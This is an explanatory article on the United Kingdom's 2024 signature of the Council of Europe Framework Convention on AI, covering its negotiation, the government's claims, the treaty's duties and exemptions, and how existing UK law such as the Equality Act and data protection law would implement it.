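# The United Kingdom's signature of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI

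## The signing in Vilnius and how the government explained it

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, or AI Convention, is an international treaty drawn up by the Council of Europe. Its full title adds "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", and it aims to keep AI systems consistent with these three principles from design to retirement. Shabana Mahmood, then Lord Chancellor and Justice Secretary, signed it for the United Kingdom in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 5 September 2024, the first day on which any state could sign. The next step is ratification, but the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists only a signature for the UK, in a table whose latest entry dates from June 2026.

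The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 member states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union and older, and the UK has belonged to it since its foundation in 1949. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which the Human Rights Act 1998 gives effect to in UK law. The Council can't legislate for its members, but it writes treaties that each state can choose to join. In August 2025 the Foreign Office minister Baroness Chapman said the UK had signed 151 of them, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Council of Europe* (2025). She presented them as a way for the UK to keep shaping international norms after leaving the EU.

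### How the text came about

Work on the treaty began in 2019, when the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, set up an expert committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. The expert committee's December 2020 study presented two options, an ordinary convention that would impose fairly concrete duties and give rights to individuals, or a framework convention that would set out broad principles and leave states considerable freedom in applying them. According to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), the study listed advantages of a framework convention, including that detailed rules might be premature, more states would be willing to join, and rigid regulation could hinder innovation. The treaty became a framework convention.

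A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in 2022 and negotiated the text. All 46 member states took part, along with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia. The committee met in ten plenary sessions, and a smaller drafting group worked on the contentious points in private. The Explanatory Report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) lists 68 representatives of civil society and industry who took part as observers. But Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a civil liberties group's account from the time, cites a press report that the United States had asked for a closed drafting group so that countries' positions would not become public.

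The treaty's requirements became looser during the negotiations. The first version, the "zero draft" of June 2022, applied to AI activities by both public bodies and private companies. It also gave individuals specific rights, such as a right to human review and a right of access to relevant records. Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the negotiators had dropped both features by July 2023. The final text places duties only on states. Each state must still address the risks from private companies' AI, but Article 3(1)(b), the private-sector clause, lets it choose how.

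### The British part in the negotiations

When Mahmood signed the convention, her ministry said that the UK had played "a key role in the negotiations". The claim is hard to check because the Council of Europe keeps national positions confidential, as it has for its treaties since the 1960s. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory papers in 2025, the committee's secretariat replied that they were not publicly accessible. The only available evidence is one leaked document and a few second-hand reports.

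The leaked document is the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022). The UK was one of only seven member states that had sent in comments, and its submission is seven pages long, so British officials were at least engaged early. Statewatch, which published the compilation, describes the submission as "initial official-level views" from a time when the country was between administrations (Liz Truss replaced Boris Johnson as Prime Minister that week). Statewatch notes that the UK, unlike several other delegations, did not ask for the treaty to cover the private sector, and takes this as a sign of agreement with the US government.

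That inference is shaky. Statewatch thought that the zero draft covered only AI systems operated by the public sector. If so, a delegation's silence would mean it was content with a narrow treaty. But the scope clause that Stoyanova quotes covered both the public and private sectors. Another submission in the same compilation fits Stoyanova's reading. In it, the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission complained that the *stricter* rules applied only to public bodies. If the draft already covered companies, a delegation could have been silent because it had no objection.

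In January 2024 the talks stalled over whether the treaty should cover private companies. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a law firm's briefing, names the UK, the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan as states that had threatened not to sign if it did. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* gives a similar list without Israel, and Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* gives a similar list that includes it. These accounts may well rely on the same few leaks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had its own source. The UK was the only Council of Europe member among the five states, and the others were observers, which matters for judging British influence.

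The private-sector clause resolved the deadlock. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media for *Europe adopts first "binding" treaty on AI* that the UK and the United States had lobbied for the opt-in because they wanted a lighter touch. In October 2024 the Labour peer Lord Browne told the House of Lords that the clause was the result of American insistence, and did not mention Britain. The claim of "a key role" may be true, but the only British influence that anyone has described in public was towards a treaty that requires less of companies, and the ministry's announcement gives little indication of that.

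The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024. In a report, a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) regretted the draft's unequal treatment of public and private actors and wanted member states to apply the treaty's principles fully to companies when they ratified.

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, seven weeks after the treaty was adopted, and Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as Prime Minister. The new government had to decide whether to sign a treaty that its Conservative predecessor had negotiated, and it signed nine weeks after the election. There is no sign that the new ministers tried to reopen the text, and by then they could not have done so on their own.

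### 5 September 2024

Justice ministers had come to Vilnius mainly for a conference on accountability for international crimes in Ukraine, and the programme in the Council of Europe's *Justice Ministers discuss accountability for crimes committed in Ukraine* lists the treaty ceremony before the meeting. The ministers' joint declaration addresses Russia's aggression (Council of Europe, 2024). Mahmood spent part of the visit discussing a special tribunal to try that aggression as a crime.

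Ten signatories signed the AI Convention that day, according to the Council of Europe. Seven were member states: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino and the United Kingdom. The other three were Israel, the United States and the European Union. France, Germany and the EU's other large members did not sign individually because the EU signed as a body, so the UK was by far the largest Council of Europe member to sign in its own name. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, welcomed the treaty with the words "EU law goes global" (De La Feld, 2024, *Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted*).

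Reaction in the UK was mild and mostly favourable. The Law Gazette called the signature the government's first step towards regulating AI. Nick Emmerson, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, welcomed it as a milestone for the legal sector and said it was "just the beginning".

### The press release

The government's fullest explanation on the day was a Ministry of Justice press release, *UK signs first international treaty addressing risks of artificial intelligence* (2024). It begins with the threats that AI may pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, then mentions benefits such as higher productivity and better cancer detection, followed by the risks of misinformation and of biased data that may prejudice decisions. Mahmood's statement put the benefits first. She said AI could improve public services and "turbocharge" growth, but "we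 must not let AI shape us – we must shape AI". Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, focused more on the economy, saying that AI could drive growth and a productivity revolution only if people trusted it, and that the treaty would help to earn that trust.

The ministry then described three "over-arching safeguards", which match the subjects in the treaty's title more closely than its chapters. Protecting human rights means using people's data appropriately, respecting their privacy and preventing discrimination by AI. Protecting democracy means that countries take steps to stop AI from undermining public institutions and processes. Under the rule of law, the ministry said "signatory countries" were responsible for regulating AI-specific risks and keeping their citizens safe.

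The ministry said that existing laws and measures would be "enhanced" after ratification, and that the government would work with regulators, the devolved administrations and local authorities to implement the new requirements. There is a practical reason for this cooperation, because the treaty defines a "public authority" as a public body at any level, including regional and municipal ones. The duties would therefore apply to a council in Leeds or a health board in Scotland as well as a Whitehall department. The ministry gave no date for ratification.

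In places, the ministry promised more than a framework treaty can deliver. It wrote that the treaty would ensure that "any technology is managed within strict parameters" and would commit countries to act against whatever fell outside them. The treaty has no such parameters. It contains no list of high-risk systems and no technical limits, and according to the Explanatory Report it is not meant to regulate AI technologies as such. States have a "margin of flexibility" in how they carry it out. They may adopt new measures or keep old ones, and the report accepts guidance, circulars and other measures without legal force. The Council of Europe's summary mentions bans and moratoria on particular uses as a possibility for national authorities. The ministry also wrote of managing "AI products", but as Stoyanova notes, the treaty is not a product safety regime, unlike the EU's AI Act, which sets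 rules for systems placed on the market.

The treaty still has substance. Stoyanova argues that its abstract duties aren't necessarily weak, since the requirement of full consistency with human rights law gives them content that courts and monitoring bodies can develop. But this argument concerns how broad principles may become stricter over time, while the phrase "strict parameters" suggests limits that already exist.

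Lord Vallance, the science minister, made more modest claims for the treaty when he answered questions in the Lords on 15 October 2024. He told peers that it introduced no new human rights and could work alongside the existing legal framework without new red tape (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 15th October 2024*, 2024). His account is much closer to the Explanatory Report than the press release is.

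### Which documents explain the treaty

Because these accounts differ, the standing of each matters. A press release has no legal role in interpreting a treaty, and it is good evidence of little beyond what the government wanted the public to understand. Its exact contents can also be uncertain. The Law Gazette attributed to the ministry an example about the Online Safety Act and biased data that does not appear in the version on the government's website.

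The Explanatory Report carries more weight. The committee that negotiated the AI Convention prepared it alongside the text, a practice the Council of Europe adopted in the 1960s instead of publishing states' negotiating papers. According to its second paragraph, the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, though it may help readers understand the provisions. Stoyanova treats it as a supplementary aid to interpretation, which international law allows, and possibly as part of the context for reading the treaty's words.

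The British government writes an explanatory memorandum for each treaty it lays before Parliament under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. Parliament scrutinises the treaty at this stage, known as the CRaG procedure, before it can be ratified. In the memorandum, ministers have to explain what the treaty would oblige the UK to do and how they mean to do it. It would be a far better guide to what will change in Britain than anything issued in Vilnius.

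### What a signature does

Signing a treaty of this kind formally expresses support but does not make a state a Party. The UK would become a Party, and so be bound by the treaty, only once it had deposited an instrument of ratification with the Council of Europe and the treaty was in force. The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states. The ministry placed duties on "signatory countries", but the precise term is "Parties". Mahmood's signature also did not change UK law, so nobody can win a case in a British court by relying on it.

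A signature does have one legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the general rules for treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a Party. The United States did so in 2002, when it told the United Nations that it would not join the International Criminal Court, whose statute it had signed less than two years earlier.

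The Article 18 duty restricts the UK very little in the case of the AI Convention. The treaty's stated purpose is to keep activities in the life of AI systems fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government can pass no AI legislation, or take years to ratify, without defeating that purpose. It would have to do something drastic, such as requiring public bodies to use AI for political repression and closing off every route of complaint. Such a law would almost certainly breach the ECHR, which already binds the UK. It is hard to think of a realistic British policy that Article 18 would forbid and the ECHR would allow.

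Mahmood's signature also left open how the United Kingdom will deal with private companies' AI, the most contested point of the negotiations. A state must declare its approach either when it signs or when it ratifies. Norway declared in Vilnius that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations in full to companies. Overheid.nl lists no declaration from the United Kingdom.

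## What the treaty would require of the United Kingdom

If the UK ratified the AI Convention, the treaty's duties would fall on the state. Most would require it to "adopt or maintain" measures towards some end, such as transparency or equal treatment. Even a law passed decades ago can meet such a duty if it still works when an AI system makes or shapes a decision. How much would change in Britain therefore depends on which systems and organisations the treaty covers and how specific each duty is.

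### Which AI systems and which organisations

Article 2 of the treaty defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the drafters took this definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which had revised it in November 2023. They meant it to exclude simpler software that only carries out rules set by people. The definition would cover a program that has learned from past cases which benefit claims look fraudulent, but not one that rejects every claim from anyone whose income is above a fixed limit. The UK could define the term more precisely in its own law, but not more narrowly.

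Article 3 narrows the treaty's scope to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that forecasts how much road salt a county needs would rarely be covered.

The duties depend on who is using or building the system. Under Article 3(1)(a), each Party must apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". For all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each Party must declare whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI (Articles 4 to 22, which contain nearly all the substance) to these actors or by taking "other appropriate measures".

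This second route still carries a binding duty. The Explanatory Report states that a Party must do more than acknowledge the risks, but that it need not pass new legislation and voluntary measures may be enough. A Party can change its declaration at any time. The drafters expected governments that took this looser route to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolved, though the treaty does not oblige them to.

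Three signatories have made declarations about private companies. Norway will apply Chapters II to VI in full. The EU declared on ratifying that it would do so through its AI Act. Ukraine declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" and repeated much of the clause's wording but named no measures, which shows how little detail a declaration needs to contain. The other 18 signatories in Overheid.nl's record, including the UK, have made no such declaration, so its absence is weak evidence of what the UK intends.

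The Council of Europe's *Compilation of comments received on the [DRAFT] Handbook on human rights* (2025) records British officials' comments from February 2025 on a draft handbook about human rights and AI. The draft described the private-sector clause as a choice open to states. The officials asked for more emphasis on the fact that states "shall" address the risks from private actors. They evidently accept that the clause is binding, but they did not indicate which route the UK would take.

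### National security, defence and research

Article 3 also contains three exemptions of differing strength. It excludes national defence unconditionally. When Lord West, a Labour peer, asked in the Lords about weapons that fire without a human decision, Lord Vallance replied that the treaty did not apply to military matters.

A Party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, whether a government agency or a private contractor carries them out. Those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The ECHR would therefore continue to limit how MI5 uses AI, but the UK would not have to apply the AI Convention's rules on documentation, testing and complaints to that use.

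The treaty covers ordinary policing, which the drafters specified includes preventing and investigating crime, and even responding to threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. A single police force could be only partly covered, since some officers investigate burglaries and others terrorism. The treaty does not specify who decides where the boundary lies, and in practice the government would probably make the first judgement.

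The research exemption covers systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. Training a model in a laboratory would usually be exempt, but testing it on shoppers in a high street might not be. Once a system is available for use, the drafters expected it to comply in principle, including in its design and development.

### Human rights, democracy and the seven principles

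Article 4 requires states to take measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with their existing human rights obligations. For the UK, that mainly means the ECHR, along with the United Nations treaties it has ratified. The drafters explained that governments must review their existing laws to check that they remain effective as AI develops.

Article 5, on democracy, is less strict. Parties must have measures that "seek to ensure" that AI is not used to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or access to justice. They must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The drafters' examples include cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections and action against disinformation. They added that the article does not change existing standards on free expression, so it would be hard to argue that it requires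 the UK to ban political deepfakes.

Articles 7 to 13 set out seven principles, which each Party must implement in a manner appropriate to its own legal system.

| Article | Principle | What each Party must do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Human dignity and individual autonomy | Have measures to respect both |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight | Ensure adequate requirements for the context and risk, including on identifying AI-generated content |
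| 9 | Accountability and responsibility | Ensure accountability for adverse impacts |
| 10 | Equality and non-discrimination | Have measures aimed at equal treatment and at overcoming existing inequalities |
| 11 | Privacy and personal data | Ensure protection, with effective safeguards for individuals |
| 12 | Reliability | Promote reliable systems, "as appropriate" |
| 13 | Safe innovation | Enable supervised test environments, "as appropriate" |

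The treaty requires a Party to "ensure" privacy protection but only to "promote" reliability, and Article 13 merely calls upon it to act. British officials objected when the handbook's draft stated that AI activities "must comply" with the seven principles. In their view, the duty is to adopt or maintain measures with regard to each objective, which fits the wording of the articles. On this reading, one biased system in one town hall would not by itself show that the UK had broken Article 10, but a lack of any working measures against bias would. The officials also rejected any suggestion that Article 11 obliges Parties to comply with Convention 108+, the updated version of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty.

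### Remedies and procedural safeguards

Article 14 comes closest to giving individuals something they could use. Parties must ensure accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, to the extent that their international obligations already require remedies. In support of this, they need measures to ensure that:

- someone documents the relevant information about any system that could significantly affect human rights, and provides it to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected
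- this information is sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed"
- they can complain to a competent authority.

The British officials described Article 14 as "more passive" than the handbook suggested, and said it was a matter of making existing remedies available for AI-related breaches. This describes the article's first paragraph reasonably well but understates the second. The Explanatory Report refers to "specific new obligations" in this part of the treaty. The documentation duties address the problem that a remedy may be useless to somebody who can't find out how a system reached its result. The officials did leave the handbook's sentence about documentation in place.

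The duties apply only above the thresholds of "significantly" and "substantially", and each Party may decide what those words mean, consistent with its human rights obligations. Governments may also restrict disclosure for reasons such as public order and security.

Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards wherever an AI system significantly affects human rights. It does not mention human review of decisions, although earlier drafts did. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024), the report behind PACE's criticism of the text, the Icelandic parliamentarian Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir asked for the reference to be restored. Human review now appears only in the Explanatory Report, as an example of what a safeguard should include. Parties must also seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI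 system and not a human. The drafters thought a chatbot on a government website would probably trigger this duty.

### Managing risk, and the question of bans

Article 16, the most detailed part of the treaty, requires each Party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must account for the severity and likelihood of harm, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of people whose rights are at stake and require testing before first use and after significant changes.

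A government still has considerable choice in how it organises risk assessments. It could sort AI systems into risk categories by regulation, leave assessment to the organisations that run the systems, or require it only for certain kinds of system.

Article 16(4) requires each Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty names no such use. The UK could comply by examining a practice seriously and concluding that no ban was needed. Ævarsdóttir thought this left governments too much leeway and proposed requiring them to set up mechanisms for bans or limits, but the negotiating states kept the weaker wording.

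### A police force and a private employer

Two cases show how much the UK's duties depend on Article 3. Suppose a British police force buys facial recognition software from a company and uses it to look for wanted people in a crowd. The force is a public authority doing ordinary police work, so every duty described above applies to the UK for this use of the software.

The UK would need measures to ensure that the force assesses and documents the system's effects on privacy and equality. Testing would have to look for errors that fall more heavily on some ethnic groups, a known risk when the training data do not represent the population. A person stopped after a false match would need a way to complain and, subject to the limits on disclosure, enough information to challenge the decision. An officer with the training and authority to overrule the software should check its matches. The duty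 to tell people about the AI would probably have little effect here, because the drafters did not intend it to apply to law enforcement work that notification would defeat. Amnesty International had asked for a clear red line against public facial recognition, but the treaty would not prohibit it, and Article 16(4) would leave the decision to the UK.

In an exchange reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), Lord Browne told the Lords on 15 October 2024 that Article 3 gave states a choice about how to apply the principles to private actors, "including those operating at the state's behest". He asked how the treaty would affect firms that supply facial recognition to the Home Office and the police. Lord Vallance answered that it applied to the public sector and "to the public sector when using the private sector". He said there was an obligation to consider how to take other private activity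 into account.

Vallance was right on the main point and Browne was wrong. The discretion in Article 3(1)(b) applies only to private actors that Article 3(1)(a) does not cover, and Article 3(1)(a) expressly includes those working for public authorities. The Explanatory Report mentions companies under contract, public procurement and the private provision of public services. Browne's worry still has some basis, because a company may have designed and trained its software for the general market years before any police force bought it, and it is arguable whether the company was acting on anyone's behalf at that stage. The force's own duties would partly close this gap, since it could hardly test and document a product without the supplier's cooperation, which it could require in the contract. Vallance also slightly understated the duty concerning other companies, since the treaty requires states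 to address the risks, not just consider them.

The drafters listed recruitment among the uses of AI that can harm human rights, and PACE argued in 2020 that the law should always treat AI in recruitment as "high risk". If a private retailer used AI to screen job applicants, the treaty's requirements would depend on the UK's declaration, because the retailer would not be acting for the state. If the UK followed Norway, it would need measures to give a rejected applicant the same kinds of documentation, safeguards and means of complaint as the person stopped by the police, wherever the effect on human rights was significant. If it chose "other appropriate measures", it could rely on general law, guidance to employers or a voluntary code, provided that these addressed the risks. An NHS trust that screened applicants with the same software would fall under Article 3(1)(a) whatever the declaration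 said.

### Who would check that the UK complied

A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the governments that have joined, would supervise the treaty at the international level. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it when necessary, or when a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. Under Article 23, it can identify problems and recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty. The recommendations are not binding, though the drafters expected governments to take them into account in good faith.

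The UK would have to report to the Conference within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that. Each report would have to describe what the UK had done about both public authorities and private companies. Ævarsdóttir saw this duty as compensation for the looser private-sector clause, and pointed out that no equivalent duty exists for the national security exemption.

Article 26 requires each Party to establish or designate at least one national body to oversee compliance. This body must act independently and impartially, and have the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Existing regulators can fill this role, and the drafters also allowed for oversight units inside government bodies if they were sufficiently separate from those they supervise. Ævarsdóttir wanted the article to guarantee powers to investigate and to act on complaints, but the final text does not list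 them.

The treaty has no court, and individuals cannot complain to the Conference. Complaints under Article 14 go to a national authority. Someone whose ECHR rights were at stake could still apply to the European Court of Human Rights after exhausting domestic remedies, but that court would decide whether the UK had violated the ECHR, not the AI Convention. Article 29 requires Parties that disagree about the treaty to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means. A Party can leave the treaty at roughly three months' notice.

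### Loopholes and the case for flexibility

Lord Browne also called the enforcement procedures "somewhat vague", and others raised similar concerns. Lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, found no strict enforcement criteria and thought this could limit the treaty's impact. Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group argued that the treaty was not especially binding because it was opt-in. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, warned before the text was final that such general provisions would lead countries to apply it differently. The European network of national human rights institutions objected to the frequent use of phrases like "where appropriate".

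Ævarsdóttir agreed with much of this. She called the private-sector arrangement "à la carte" and considered a full exemption for national security unjustified, because human rights treaties already let states restrict many rights on security grounds when the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The treaty includes none of the eleven amendments she proposed.

Yet she supported the treaty, and her reasons are the best case for its loose drafting. AI crosses borders, so an agreement gains value when countries outside Europe join it, but their legal systems differ too much for one detailed set of rules. The Parties can also make a general text stricter over time by interpreting it and adding agreements on particular sectors. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director, pointed to the Council's treaties on data protection and cybercrime, which became global benchmarks with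 the help of similar committees. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because the cybercrime treaty requires its Parties to criminalise specified acts, which gives its committee more definite obligations to work with.

The record so far supports part of Ævarsdóttir's case. By June 2026, five of the eleven non-European states that had taken part in the negotiations had signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Several of them had reportedly threatened to stay out of a treaty that covered companies, so a stricter text would probably have attracted fewer. Ævarsdóttir also expected every Council of Europe member that ratified to apply the treaty fully to private actors, but Overheid.nl records that Ukraine, a member, has already declared that it will take the treaty's other option. She also hopes that reporting and peer pressure will tighten the rules over time, but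 nobody can test this until Parties begin to file their reports.

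## How ministers say it would be carried out in UK law

A Party can meet most of the AI Convention's duties with its existing laws, so the British government could in principle ratify the treaty and change very little. Ministers have not said plainly whether they intend to. In September 2024 they promised better laws, but by June 2026 they were stressing how much the treaty leaves to each state.

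### What ministers have said

The Ministry of Justice made the firmest commitment on the day of signature, writing in *UK signs first international treaty addressing risks of artificial intelligence* that existing laws and measures "will be enhanced" after ratification. The Online Safety Act example reported by the Law Gazette also appears in the copy circulated by Publicnow (2024), a press release distributor, so the ministry seems to have issued it and then left it off the website. The example is odd because the Act mainly covers illegal content and material harmful to children on social media, search engines and pornography sites, and has little to do with problems such as a biased recruitment tool. Ministers appear to have named no other law that the treaty would improve.

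In October 2024, Lord Vallance told the Lords that the treaty brought no new human rights and need not mean red tape, which suggested smaller changes. In the same exchange, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell asked whether the AI Bill promised in Labour's manifesto would implement the treaty. Vallance called the Bill "a different proposition" and said the government would bring the treaty forward "in the usual way", with wide consultation.

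The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the fullest account in February 2026 to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers. He saw "no significant obstacles" to putting the treaty into effect, because it largely involves applying countries' existing human rights regimes to AI, according to the committee's uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). But he also described the necessary work as "pretty extensive", given the treaty's "sweeping scope". He said it was "still an open question" whether the UK would extend the duties to private companies in general.

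On 23 June 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones quoted the words "will be enhanced" to the technology minister Baroness Lloyd and asked what steps the government would take. She replied that the treaty is flexible and "does not create new human rights obligations", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She said it gives states "broad discretion" over how they implement it, including through sector-led regulation. This fits the UK's approach, which leaves AI to existing regulators and general laws.

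These statements are just about compatible, because a treaty may create no new rights and still oblige governments to do new things to protect existing ones. Lloyd is also right about the form of implementation, which the European Commission (2025) likewise describes as a matter of "legislative, administrative or other measures". But she went further than Vallance, who had denied only that there were new rights. Her denial of new human rights obligations is harder to reconcile with the drafters' reference to "specific new obligations" on documentation, or with the "new requirements" in the Ministry of Justice's own press release.

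The UK can choose how to implement the convention, but it must still achieve the required result. Lloyd did not say whether current law already does so or which parts need work. The September 2024 promise to enhance current law still needs a plan if that law falls short, though there was little to enhance if the law is already sufficient.

### What existing law already covers

Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the law does not distinguish between AI and older statistical methods. Anyone who uses either must comply with the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and data protection law. A case about police facial recognition shows how these laws work together and how much they can already do.

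In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had brought a judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. The judges found that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where, which breached the right to privacy under the ECHR. The force's data protection assessment was deficient as a result. The force had also failed in its Equality Act duty to consider equality, because it had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The court held that the manufacturer's wish to keep its training data confidential did not excuse this failure.

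Much of what the AI Convention would require for such a system was therefore already law in 2020, at least for the police. But Bridges could sue because he had seen the marked police van. If an algorithm moves someone down a housing list, they may never learn there is anything to challenge, and a claimant normally has at most three months to begin a judicial review.

Each of these laws also has limits. The Human Rights Act binds public authorities, including private bodies when they perform public functions, but it gives nobody a direct claim against an ordinary company. When the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti raised this gap with Narayan, he pointed to equality law, particularly in employment. The Equality Act also covers services and housing, so it applies to shops, banks and landlords, but it deals only with discrimination, not privacy or free expression. The advance duty that the Welsh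 police breached applies only to public functions. Northern Ireland has separate equality laws, which is one practical reason why implementation would involve the devolved administrations.

Data protection law applies to both companies and public bodies, and it comes closest to regulating AI decisions directly. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rules on significant decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. An organisation must tell people about such a decision and let them give their views, have a person intervene and contest the outcome. Narayan, when asked which regulators could block a risky system, cited this Act as the obvious case where an organisation must satisfy conditions before deployment. He did not mention that the Act had loosened the previous rule, under which organisations needed a contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent to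 make such decisions. Comparable limits now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

The government also has an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which central departments publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. The standard is government policy, not statute, and is not mandatory for councils or police forces.

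| Treaty duty | When a public body uses AI | When a private company uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for human rights (Article 4) | Human Rights Act | No direct claim under that Act |
| Equality (Article 10) | Equality Act, with an advance duty to consider equality | Equality Act, without the advance duty |
| Privacy (Article 11) | Human Rights Act and data protection law | Data protection law |
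| Information for affected people (Articles 8, 14 and 15) | Partial: data protection notices and some published records | Partial: data protection notices |
| Risk and impact assessment (Article 16) | Partial: data protection and equality duties | Partial: only where the system uses personal data |
| Considering bans (Article 16(4)) | Case by case | Case by case |
| Independent oversight (Article 26) | Several regulators | Several regulators |

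### The two widest gaps

The first weakness is that people may not be told when AI has informed a decision about them. The AI Convention's documentation duties cover decisions that AI made or "substantially informed", whereas the 2025 Act's safeguards stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved. If a fraud-detection system gives a benefit claim a high risk score, and an official considers the score before suspending the payment, the claimant has no right under those safeguards to learn that the score existed. She could ask for the personal data that the department holds about her, but she would first have to suspect something, and the department might refuse her request in order to protect its fraud investigations. A transparency record on a government website would show only that such a tool exists.

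The Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the boundary in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), saying that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement. An official who approves four hundred scores a day is nominally making each decision, and the law needs to be clearer about whether that counts as meaningful involvement. The committee also wanted a duty to state when and how organisations use AI that significantly affects people, which no general UK law now imposes.

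The other gap is in how private systems are assessed. Data protection law requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A retailer that screens job applicants with AI would usually have to carry one out and, where appropriate, seek applicants' views, much as Article 16 provides. But it need not publish the result or assess risks to democracy or the rule of law, which Article 16 also covers. A company that builds and sells the screening software may have no equivalent duty to assess how its customers use it.

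The committee saw this last point as a general fault of British law, which mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system and so leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. Regulators have no power to test systems before release or to block them. Narayan had largely conceded this in February, when he said that most regulators check compliance afterwards, as they do for other technologies. He relied instead on the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models before release, but developers work with it voluntarily and it has no statutory powers.

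The treaty is so loosely worded that the UK might not breach it by ratifying it now. For public bodies, the government could probably meet most of the remaining requirements by extending its transparency standard to councils and the police, and by telling people when AI has contributed to a decision about them. Companies would be harder to cover, because the UK would almost certainly need new legislation on information and risk assessment if it followed Norway's example. Current law looks adequate only if the UK takes the looser route of "other appropriate measures". Lloyd's defence of sector-led regulation therefore suggests that the UK would take this route, although Narayan had called the matter open four months earlier.

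### What became of the AI Bill

Vallance kept the planned AI Bill separate from the treaty, although it might have been the obvious place for such legislation. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. In its press release on the treaty, it repeated the plan and called the future law "highly-targeted". Vallance told peers it would apply only to a limited number of companies at the very forefront of AI. He had good reason to keep it separate, because such a law would have done little for the benefit claimant or the rejected job applicant.

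The Bill has not appeared. In early 2025 the government still said in its *FST letter on AI governance* that it would make the AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) a statutory body. A year later the promise had become conditional. On 3 February 2026 Lord Leong told the Lords, "We will legislate where necessary", and added that the government would do so carefully (Westminster Brief, 2026).

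Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister that summer, and on 20 July Narayan became Minister for Artificial Intelligence with a right to attend Cabinet. This raised AI's status in government but brought a Bill no closer. In a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote only that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported on 8 October that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) told an audience at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary", repeating Leong's wording almost exactly.

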